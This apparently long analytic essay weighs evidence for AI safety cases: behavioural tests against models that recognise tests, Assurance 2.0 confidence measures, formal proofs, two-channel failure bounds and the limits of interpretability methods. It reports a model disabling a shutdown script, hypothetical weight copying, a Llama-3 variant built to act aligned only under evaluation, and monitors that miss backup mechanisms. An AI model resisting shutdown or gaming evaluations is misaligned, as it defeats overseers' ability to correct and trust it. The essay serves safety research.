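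A single bad act can be far stronger evidence than its absence. Suppose a scheming model has a 5% chance of trying to copy its own weights during a round of tests, and a harmless model has a one in 10,000 chance. If the initial probability that the model is scheming is 20%, an attempt raises it to 99%, while no attempt lowers it only to 19.2%.

These figures assume that harmless models almost never do the same thing, but sometimes they do. The DeepMind team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning showed that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or comply. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. If confusion gives a harmless model a 2% chance of doing this, the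 same observation raises a 20% suspicion only to 38%.

Inspecting a model's internals has a similar asymmetry. Nanda is more hopeful that interpretability could demonstrate misalignment than that finding none would be very informative. This asymmetry is unfavourable for a safety case, which argues that the system is safe.

### A model that recognises the test

The strongest reply to the demand for behaviour is that some models could pass any number of tests. Let A be a harmless model, and let B be a model that responds exactly as A would whenever it recognises a test and does harm in some other situations. If B recognises every test in an audit, each possible transcript T is equally likely from either model:

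P(T | A) / P(T | B) = 1.

The Bayes factor is 1 however many tests the auditors run, so a 20% suspicion is still 20% after a million of them.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for finite audits and describes a working example, built from Meta's Llama-3, that standard tests could not distinguish from an aligned version. The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that the model recognises the tests. The example shows that such a model can exist, but its makers built it to switch behaviour when it saw explicit signs of an evaluation, so it isn't evidence that ordinary training produces such models. Sonnet 4.5 is better evidence that the problem at least partly arises in practice.

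The theorem doesn't cover observation of real use, which Anthropic relied on for Mythos Preview. But a developer can't wait for a rare catastrophe to happen before learning whether a model would cause one.

The theorem also leaves open whether inspection would succeed where testing fails. A and B must differ somewhere in their weights or surrounding software, but the available tools may not find the difference. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that relying on tests of a model's tendencies means trusting that the model can't game them, but that research on lie detection is not yet ready to replace those tests.

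The reply works against any rule that only behaviour counts. Under such a rule, no audit could support the safety of a model that recognises audits, even if someone had a tool that could read the model's intentions. The reply doesn't refute Redwood Research's essay, which is about proving misalignment to others. A commenter on that essay combined the two Redwood arguments and concluded that the situation "looks really rough", because behaviour can't rule out scheming and internal evidence won't convince people that a model is scheming.

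In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher himself, says he would for now base a risk assessment mainly on large teams of people and AI systems trying to expose a model's weaknesses. He notes that behaviour revealed the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that as far as the public knows, no study of its internals played a part. But he expects such tests to start failing as the stakes rise, and would invest in interpretability now so that it is ready when they do.

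### What would change minds

According to Redwood Research's essay, internal evidence would be more convincing if internal methods picked up misalignment that behaviour had independently revealed. This would have to happen many times, and in production models rather than ones that researchers had deliberately corrupted. Developers could deliberately collect such a record. Each week, the pharmacy's developer could file a list of the conversations the probe had flagged before any pharmacist read them. If pharmacists who hadn't seen the list then found concealment in 45 of 50 flagged conversations and in 1 of 50 others, reviewers would have good reason to take the next alarm seriously, even without an explanation. Testing the claim about persuasion would require seeing what people do. If a company withdrew a profitable model because of an internal alarm alone, that would count heavily against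 the claim.

People who give weight to inspection should give it less if models pass a careful search and then misbehave in real use in ways the search was meant to detect. A few such cases would lower any estimate of d, the chance that a search finds a dangerous goal. People should also reconsider the weight they give inspection if simpler methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, keep finding the same problems with less effort.

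Behavioural tests would regain much of their value if researchers could show that a capable model does no better than chance at telling tests from real work. The theorem's assumption would then be false for that model, although a model that misbehaves only rarely could still pass a long series of tests. But a model may recognise a test without saying so, so researchers would probably have to check its activations for signs of recognition.

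## How safety engineers weigh a proof against other evidence

Safety engineers treat a proof as one item of evidence alongside tests, reviews and operating records. They ask how much it should raise confidence in the safety conclusion. That is also the useful question to ask when a search of a model's activations or a set of behavioural tests finds no problems. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this approach into Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and judging safety cases. Rushby has carried out many formal verifications himself, so the method doesn't come from a general distrust of proofs.

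Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber-risk template by Goemans and colleagues. The developer builds a positive case, in which each claim follows logically from the claims below it and evidence supports the lowest ones. The developer and outside critics then search for defeaters. Finally, decision-makers consider the remaining doubts and either accept the risk or refuse to deploy.

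### How much a result should change a reviewer's mind

Evidence rarely makes a premise certain, so Assurance 2.0 has the developer weigh it. If the evidence is heavy enough, the argument proceeds as though the premise were true. A high probability after seeing the evidence doesn't make the evidence heavy, because the reviewer may have been confident already. Two of the measures that Barrett and colleagues describe therefore compare the probability of a claim C before and after the evidence E:

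Keynes(C, E) = log( P(C | E) / P(C) )

Eells(C, E) = P(C | E) − P(C)

Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident that a model is safe, and the model then passes a test that 95% of safe models and 90% of unsafe models pass. By Bayes' rule,

P(safe | pass) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.855 / 0.945 ≈ 0.905.

The Eells measure is about 0.005. The developer could truthfully write that the model passed the test and is more than 90% likely to be safe, but the developer had nearly all of that confidence before the test. If only 10% of unsafe models passed, passing would raise confidence to 98.8%. The weaker test may still be worth running, since a failure would lower confidence to about 82%.

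A proof fits the same formula, with E as the fact that the developer obtained the proof. The reviewer has to estimate how often an unsafe system would also have yielded one, and that estimate can differ greatly between two certificates whose computations are equally correct. If the pharmacy's concealment probe recognises only instructions to conceal, almost every unsafe assistant would have received the certificate too, and it deserves about as much weight as the test that 90% of unsafe models pass. At the kiosk, the probe had detected uninstructed concealment and the certificate covered everything customers could enter, so an assistant that hid a risk would usually have set off the probe for some combination of entries and failed to get the certificate.

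Bloomfield and Rushby don't say how much weight the evidence must have, or where the probabilities should come from. Barrett and colleagues assume that both depend on the system and the stakes.

Further evidence adds most when it is unlike the evidence the reviewer already has. If E₁ is the earlier evidence and E₂ the new evidence, then

P(C | E₁, E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The ratio on the right is large when the new result is likely if the claim is true but unlikely overall. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident, based on the certificate, that the kiosk assistant never hides a risk. A second program that recomputes the certificate would almost always produce the same result whether or not the claim is true, so a match leaves confidence at about 80%. If a trial in real shops would come out clean 95% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false,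 a clean trial raises confidence to about 93%.

### Raising doubts and settling them

Assurance 2.0 sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a transcript in which the assistant hid a drug interaction. An undermining defeater is a flaw in the evidence, such as a bug in the program that computed the certificate. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence itself is sound, such as a finding that the probe responds to instructions. Checking a proof by machine addresses most undermining defeaters but no undercutting ones. Reviewers of a formal claim should therefore spend most of their time checking whether the theorem supports the claim.

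Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top one. If investigators refute the defeater, the claim regains its support. If they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. A minor problem that remains may become a residual doubt, but somebody has to judge its severity and likelihood before accepting it.

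Barrett and colleagues found this last step hard to carry out for frontier AI. The cyber safety case relies on monitoring to catch novel attacks after release, but the monitoring might be too slow. To accept that doubt, someone has to estimate the harm from kinds of attack nobody has thought of yet.

These rules are strict, but they apply only to defeaters that someone has raised. Developers want their own safety case to succeed, so Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing opponents who want to find its flaws. The opponents would come first from within the team, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outside it. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that discovered a risk of inadvertent launch. To save effort, they suggest starting with the doubts that are most likely to prove correct and easiest to investigate.

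They leave open whether refuting a defeater should restore a reviewer's earlier confidence or increase it. Bayes' rule suggests that this depends on whether the reviewer had already allowed for the defeater. A reviewer who already saw a 10% chance that the probe was mislabelled should become more confident when tests rule this out. A reviewer who had never considered the possibility will lose confidence on hearing of it, and will mostly regain that confidence when tests rule it out.

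### Why the totals need care

Suppose the pharmacy's conclusion depends on five premises: that the developer computed the certificate correctly, and the four bridging premises. A reviewer gives each a probability of 0.9. The probability that all five hold is at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts:

P(all five hold) ≥ 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If five premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all of them are true is at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5 if no two premises fail in the same situation, 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 if they are independent, and 0.9 if they all fail in the same situations. Anyone who reports a figure above 0.5 is therefore making a further assumption about how the premises are related.

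A flawless proof would make only one of the five premises certain. The guarantee would then be 0.6, or about 0.66 if the premises are independent. If the developer instead left confidence in the computation at 0.9 and halved the doubt about each bridging premise, the guarantee would be 0.7, or about 0.73 if the premises are independent.

Barrett and colleagues ran the same two calculations on a small part of the cyber safety case, using invented probabilities for illustration. Multiplying gave a confidence of 0.2. Adding up the doubts gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. With either calculation, a writer who splits a claim into more parts, each better justified, may end up with a lower total. Assurance 2.0 allows manual corrections for this, but the corrections are matters of opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the totals only to compare versions of an argument or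 to see where more work would help.

Many practitioners are even more sceptical. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, researchers asked 19 of them how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of numerical methods, and only one had a positive view. An earlier review by Graydon and Holloway found that such methods can produce implausible results, and that their advocates had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them.

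To make the input probabilities less arbitrary, Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 40 kinds of expert. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters from the cyber template was correct. Seven received between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that a model might scheme to get round the fine-tuning that evaluators use to reveal its abilities, received 19%. Repeated runs gave similar answers, which helps when comparing two safety cases. But all 50 experts were the same model and could share its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figures are right.

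### What can go wrong with a proof

A reviewer who wants to know how much doubt a proof leaves can start from a list of its possible faults. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, gives such a list for conventional software and suggests how much each fault should worry an assessor:

| Hazard | How to reduce it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are wrong | Challenge the safety case as a whole | Left out of the calculation |
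| The formal statements contradict each other, so that anything follows from them | Construct an example that satisfies them all | None, once someone has done this |
| The formal statements are consistent but don't express what people meant | Try to prove things that ought to follow, and look for counterexamples to things that shouldn't | Largest |
| The analysis leaves gaps, for instance between the verified design and the running code | Verify more levels, and test the finished program | Next largest |
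| The proof tool accepts a false theorem | Use a tool with a tiny trusted core, or check the proof with several tools | Smallest |

Rushby worries least about flaws in the verification tool, which non-specialists tend to worry about most. All the major verification systems have had flaws, but he knew of no false result that had reached wider use. That record comes mostly from proofs that people guided, however, and an AI prover trained to satisfy the checker would be more likely to find and exploit a flaw in it.

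Rushby has better reasons to worry about what the formal statements mean. Researchers mechanically checked a number of specifications written in the formal language Z, some of them from industry, and found flaws in most. Such flaws don't always matter. Others found mistakes in several of Rushby's own specifications, but none invalidated the theorems he had claimed.

Rushby attaches rough numbers to the ranking. He considers a chance of about 10⁻⁴ that verified software is imperfect, and would attribute most of that to misstatement and gaps, and about 10⁻⁵ to the tool. He thinks an assessor could justify about 10⁻⁴ each for misstatement and gaps. Those two add up to twice the total, so he must mean all these figures only as orders of magnitude. The ranking rests on his experience, and he says nobody had yet tried to assign such numbers to real systems.

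The hazard he leaves out seems to be the main cause of failure in safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers could move fuel between the tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one was rated healthier. That computer was issuing correct commands but couldn't transmit them. A separate low-fuel warning had no effect, because the system was designed to disregard it unless both computers had failed. Proving that each component met its requirements would not have helped, because the requirements were wrong.

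Rushby can set this hazard aside because he is considering a small program whose requirements come directly from the safety case, so a mistake in them would discredit the whole case, not just the proof. A general-purpose assistant has no such requirements. The pharmacy's certificate also has the two hazards Rushby ranks highest. The formal statement may not capture what "concealment" means, and the chain compressed and retrained the model after the analysis.

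### What aviation asks of anyone who offers a proof

Aviation regulators have had to decide when a proof can replace a test. DO-178C, the industry's guidance on aircraft software, was published in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. According to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013), the supplement lets a developer use formal methods for a few verification objectives or as "the primary source of evidence" for many. In either case, the developer must provide much more than a valid proof.

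Members of the drafting group described the conditions in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010), while the text was still a draft. The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The developer must state and justify every assumption, and must also justify the claim that the method never reports a property as true when it may be false. If engineers translated an ordinary-language requirement into formal notation, someone must show by review or analysis that the formal version is a conservative representation of the original, which may be difficult when the two differ greatly. The draft kept testing mandatory, as the main way to verify the program that actually runs.

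Moy and colleagues describe how the adopted version deals with coverage. When developers rely on tests, they must measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which helps to reveal missing tests, inadequate requirements and code that serves no stated purpose. That measurement makes no sense for a proof, so DO-333 substitutes other checks. The developer has to:

- show that the proofs cover each requirement fully and that their assumptions are justified
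- show that the requirements specify an output for every input
- look for unintended connections between inputs and outputs
- find code that no requirement calls for, by review or another non-formal analysis

Moy and colleagues add that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. A proof can cover all the cases of a written requirement, but people have to notice when they have left a requirement out.

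The supplement adds objectives for checking the use of formal methods at each stage where developers rely on them, as the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains. According to a passage quoted in *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020), a proof about source code counts towards the compiled program only if the developer verifies the translation between the two. Under aviation guidance, developers must therefore provide separate evidence for one of the pharmacy's bridging premises, that the deployed system is the one analysed.

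Airbus has worked this way on parts of the software for the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers write a formal contract for each small function and use a tool to try to prove that the code fulfils it. These proofs replace tests of individual functions. Airbus still tests the assembled software, because the higher-level requirements are written in ordinary language. The method reduced total effort, mainly by making maintenance easier.

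The pharmacy's certificate would meet the conditions on notation and soundness if the program that computes the bound is sound. It would fail the condition on translation until the developer showed that a probe score below the threshold is a conservative stand-in for "hides nothing from the customer". DO-333 has no method for showing this, because aircraft software starts from requirements that engineers can state.

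### From a proof to a failure rate

A proof that meets all these conditions still gives only a yes or a no, while aviation and nuclear safety targets are probabilities. The aviation target for a catastrophic failure is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby derives it from an example fleet of 100 aircraft that flies about 10 million hours over its lifetime. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures and the fleet should never suffer one, each failure must have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Random testing can measure software failure rates down to about 10⁻⁴, and testing to the aviation target could take 114,000 years.

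Bev Littlewood proposed connecting proofs to probabilities by asking how likely a piece of software is to be perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a critical failure however long it runs. Only imperfect software can fail in this way, so the probability of a critical failure can't exceed the probability that the software is imperfect. A proof is good evidence of perfection, but even a valid proof doesn't guarantee it, because the specification may be mistaken. Rushby's hazards are the reasons a proof might be misleading.

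The idea is most useful for a system with a backup. Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant has two separate systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code had no faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and far simpler.

Multiplying the two systems' failure rates would be a mistake here, because some demands are difficult for both. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands, the pair may fail much more often than once in a million. Experiments have confirmed that independently written programs tend to fail on the same demands. Littlewood and Rushby instead multiply one system's failure rate by the probability that the other is imperfect.

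Let pfd_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and pnp_B the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The system is safe whenever A works or B is perfect, so it can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pfd_A × pnp_B.

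The multiplication is valid because whether B is flawed is a property of the whole program, fixed before any demand arrives. Once the assessor knows how often A fails, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare this to drawing balls from two urns. One urn holds every possible demand, with black balls for those that A gets wrong. The other holds every program that a comparable team might have written for B, with black balls for the flawed ones. Drawing from one urn doesn't affect the draw from the other.

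If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands. The proof behind B leaves a 1% doubt, but without the proof the assessor could claim only 10⁻³, a bound 100 times weaker.

### When the two doubts are connected

The calculation assumes both numbers are known, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs are usually dependent. For example, seeing A fail in testing may suggest that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which makes a fault in B more likely too. The correct bound is the average of pfd_A × pnp_B over all the pairs of values the assessor considers possible. This is greater than the product of the two averages if high values of one number tend to go with high values of the other.

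Few people can specify a full joint distribution for two unknown numbers. Littlewood and Rushby suggest setting aside a probability C for any cause that would defeat both channels, and assuming that the system then fails every time. If C captures all of the dependence, the bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A is the assessor's probability that A fails and P_B the assessor's probability that B is imperfect, in both cases supposing that no such common cause exists. With C = 10⁻⁵ and the earlier figures, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the simple product.

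The common cause soon accounts for most of the total. If the developer improves both channels to 10⁻⁴, their product falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵, so further proof about B would barely lower it. British nuclear guidance recommends that claims about common-cause faults go no lower than 10⁻⁵, so an assessor who follows it can't improve the total by using a smaller C.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo found another method, which needs no assumption about dependence. An assessor who is 95% confident that A's failure rate is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure rate is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The method gives a level of confidence that the failure rate is below a bound, but it doesn't limit how high the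 rate might be if the remaining 15% of doubt proves justified.

Testing B does less to establish its perfection than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the most pessimistic assumptions, even an infinite run of successful tests need not raise confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny failure rate would also pass them. They propose claiming "quasi-perfection" instead, meaning a failure rate below some small number ε. For a reactor that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of 10⁻⁴ would give about a 99% chance of no failures. The bound then becomes

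ε × (1 − pnqp_B) + pfd_A × pnqp_B,

where pnqp_B is the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. With an ε of 10⁻⁴ and the earlier figures of 10⁻³ and 10⁻², the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so in this example the more modest claim about B makes the guarantee roughly 11 times weaker.

### Why a frontier model can't be the simple channel

All of this depends on being able to claim, with some credibility, that B may never fail. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) restricts the idea to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect". The 100,000 lines of code at Sizewell were already too many to qualify. One critical failure in final testing refutes the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then have the developer replace the whole channel.

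A frontier model has billions of weights that nobody wrote, and its developers expect it to make mistakes, so an assessor would put its probability of imperfection at practically 1. Multiplying by that probability would leave the bound practically unchanged, so using the model as the backup channel wouldn't help. A theorem about the model's internals would help only if it made perfection believable, and no theorem about one property of some activations could do that.

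The model could still serve as channel A, backed by a much simpler program. At the pharmacy's kiosk, this program could look up every pair of drugs the customer selects and print the standard warning, whatever the assistant writes. Engineers could specify and verify it, much as advocates of provable safety would verify a gatekeeper. If the assistant omits a necessary warning in 1 of 1,000 conversations and the program has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is again 10⁻⁵ before allowing for common causes. One such cause would be a shared drug database, because both channels would omit the warning for any interaction missing from it.

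The assistant's failure rate applies to randomly chosen demands. If an attacker has found a reliable way to mislead the assistant, the rate is effectively 1, and the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 1%, the chance that the lookup program is imperfect.

If a developer used the concealment probe as the simple channel, that channel would be as complex as the assistant it is supposed to check. The probe itself is only a weighted sum and a threshold, but its inputs come from the entire network, and Littlewood and Rushby apply the claim of perfection to a channel's whole design. The channel would also share nearly all its machinery with the assistant, so a single fault in how the network represents a drug interaction could lead the assistant to omit the warning and also keep the probe's score low. An assessor would have to count that possibility in C, and a proof about the probe's arithmetic would not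 reduce it.

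## Does the formal statement rule anything out?

Evidence is vacuous if every system, safe or unsafe, would have produced it. A vacuous generalisation bound is easy to recognise from the error rate it allows, but a claim about what a network represents may be vacuous despite a perfect score. Part of the disagreement over how much weight to give inspection of model internals is about how many published findings are vacuous.

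### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists placed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise yield about 50 false positives.

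*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects comparable results from AI, in which a method returns a plausible explanation of a network with random weights. An early example involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights and found that such maps could still look plausible. If a map looks plausible regardless of the weights, its plausibility is not evidence of what the classifier has learned.

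Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the same check on sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the trained model and on three versions with random weights: the model before training, one with every weight redrawn at the trained model's scale, and one that kept only the trained token vectors. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a stable representation. Each autoencoder learned from 100 million tokens and used 32 features at a time, from a dictionary with 64 times as many features as the input had activations.

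The researchers then drew 100 features from each autoencoder. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was given texts that activated a feature and wrote a description of it. It then used only that description to judge whether the tokens marked in other examples were ones that activated the feature. At the largest Pythia size, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. At the smallest sizes, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

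One likely reason is that language has structure, which random layers largely preserve. A network with random weights still starts from the same vector every time it reads "warfarin", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, and "mentions warfarin" is a correct description of it. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In the random networks, features tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained networks, the spread grew with depth, as one would expect if later layers held more abstract features. The researchers therefore claim only that the average description score doesn't reveal anything extra that autoencoders find in trained models. A feature for concealment would have to be one of the abstract ones, so a developer can't support a claim to have found one by citing a high average score for the whole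 dictionary.

### Any algorithm fits any network

Description scores are informal, and one might hope that an exact definition would do better. Causal abstraction supplies one, based on swapping internal states between runs. To apply it, researchers have to know which internal state to swap. A variable such as the sum of two numbers may be spread over many activations, so they search for an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations h as the same number of new values. They assign some of these values to the algorithm's variable and leave the rest:

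φ(h) = (v, r).

To swap the variable, they take v* from another run, apply the map in reverse, and let the network continue from

h′ = φ⁻¹(v*, r).

The share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's is the interchange-intervention accuracy.

Researchers usually require φ to be linear, but the definition does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

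- One could number all the possible inputs, as one could number all finite texts.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

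These requirements are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second, if we ignore computer rounding. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. None of the five requirements is about how the network arrives at its answers, which is what the researcher wanted to learn.

The proof constructs a map that encodes the entire input in each of the new values, which is possible because different inputs give different activations. The algorithm's variable can be calculated from the input, and so from any of these values. A swap then combines codes from two different inputs. No ordinary run produces that combination, so the reversed map can be defined to return activations for it that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations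 exist, and there are always enough unused ones to give each combination its own.

### A lookup table that passes every test

Suppose a network receives two bits and must output whether they differ. One of its layers has two activations. The first holds the input's position, from 1 to 4, in the list 00, 01, 10, 11, and the second is always 0. The rest of the network rounds the first activation to the nearest whole number and outputs yes if it is 2 or 3. This network has memorised the answers and never compares the bits.

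A researcher proposes instead that the network first computes v, whether at least one bit is 1, and then answers yes if v is true and the bits are not both 1. The researcher's map is a lookup table that codes each run as a pair containing the input twice. The first entry counts as v and the second as everything else. Moving v from the 01 run into the 00 run gives the pair (01, 00), for which the proposed algorithm answers yes. To match that answer, the table turns the pair into the activations (2, 1), since the network answers yes to any pattern that starts with 2.

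| Source of v | Source of the rest | Algorithm's answer | Activations from the table | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | No | (1, 0) | No |
| 01 | 00 | Yes | (2, 1) | Yes |
| 00 | 01 | No | (1, 1) | No |
| 11 | 01 | Yes | (2, 2) | Yes |
| 01 | 11 | No | (1, 2) | No |

The researcher can fill in the other mixed pairs in the same way, so all 16 combinations succeed and the accuracy is 100%. Suppose a colleague proposes instead that v is the first bit. The swap in the second row should then leave the answer at no, and the colleague can arrange this by changing the table's entry to (1, 3). With a few more changes like this, the colleague's algorithm also scores 100% on the same network, because each researcher filled in the table to match their own predictions.

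Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones. Learning and generalization had to be tested with experiments, as did random networks, which the theorem doesn't cover because they don't solve the task.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

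The first experiments used a small network that received four short lists of numbers. It had to output whether the first two lists were equal to each other, and the last two equal to each other, or neither pair was, as opposed to only one pair being equal. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the network computes the two equalities separately and then compares them. When they used linear maps, accuracy dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stores the equalities. This pattern disappeared with a flexible non-linear map, whose accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still scored above 80% on a network with random weights.

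The flexible map had limits. When the researchers tested the hypothesis that the network merely copies the first list before comparing anything, every kind of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing. They could fit their map to 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but not to 1.28 million, and concluded that it was too small for the complicated function the theorem requires. A map of limited size can therefore fail, so a test that uses one is not automatically vacuous.

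The language-model experiments used sentences in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should predict "Juana" as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. Among Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights, only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet with a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. These models could not do the task, so the accuracy can't have come from an algorithm they had learned for it.

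The test sentences were new, but they reused names from the map's training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they found no working map for the random 410-million-weight model. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and reasonably high with a linear one. On this evidence, the perfect scores for random models depended on reusing the names. Testing with new names distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't, even with a flexible map. This is encouraging for causal abstraction, though it comes from one task and one size of model.

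### Tens of thousands of explanations for one network

A claim can rule out random networks and still leave many possibilities open. Méloux, Portet and colleagues examined networks small enough to search exhaustively in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and, like the memorising network above, judges whether two bits differ.

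They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", consistently with the activations. They found 535.8 per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that passed every swap. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether.

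The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

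The tests still rule out some hypotheses, despite these startling numbers. For one of their networks, Méloux and colleagues list results for all 56 formulas they considered, and only four passed the swap test. They swapped the activations of actual units, without first rewriting them through a flexible map. The count of survivors also includes near-duplicates. Two of the four draw the same distinctions in the same units and differ only in which value counts as true.

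### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that people use the word "fragile" for several problems with different remedies, and separates four of them. The pharmacy's concealment probe could suffer from any of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the seed, the sample of data or an uncorrected number of tests | A probe trained on other transcripts gives different scores |
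| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | No weighted sum of activations tracks concealment |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Is concealing a risk" and "was told to conceal" both fit every training transcript |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | The probe finds information about a drug interaction, and the developer claims that the assistant uses it |

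More data and standard statistics deal with estimation error. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, and traces it to two causes.

One is underspecification, in which the data are too limited to distinguish between explanations. It mainly affects methods that look for patterns, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting a probe to a weighted sum. The pharmacy's probe is already that simple, so its developer would need different data, including transcripts in which the model concealed something without being asked to.

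The other cause is overdetermination, in which the network really contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. In the paper's example, two internal units, A and B, both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches B off, the output still equals X, so A alone looks like a complete explanation. By the same test, so does B alone. A preference for small circuits can't break the tie, because A and B are interchangeable.

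A different kind of intervention rules out the explanations that mention only one unit. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if B were the whole mechanism. Doing the same to B refutes the explanation that mentions only A, so only the explanation that includes both units is left.

This is the more worrying cause for safety work, because a monitor like the one in Grosse's sketch could miss a backup mechanism. The researcher in the example knew which interventions would separate the two pathways. In a large network, the backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right interventions as an open problem.

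### Testing against random networks

The paper also turns the random-network control into a statistical test. A researcher applies the method to the real network and to B copies with random weights, and counts how many random copies score at least as well. If that number is k, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%.

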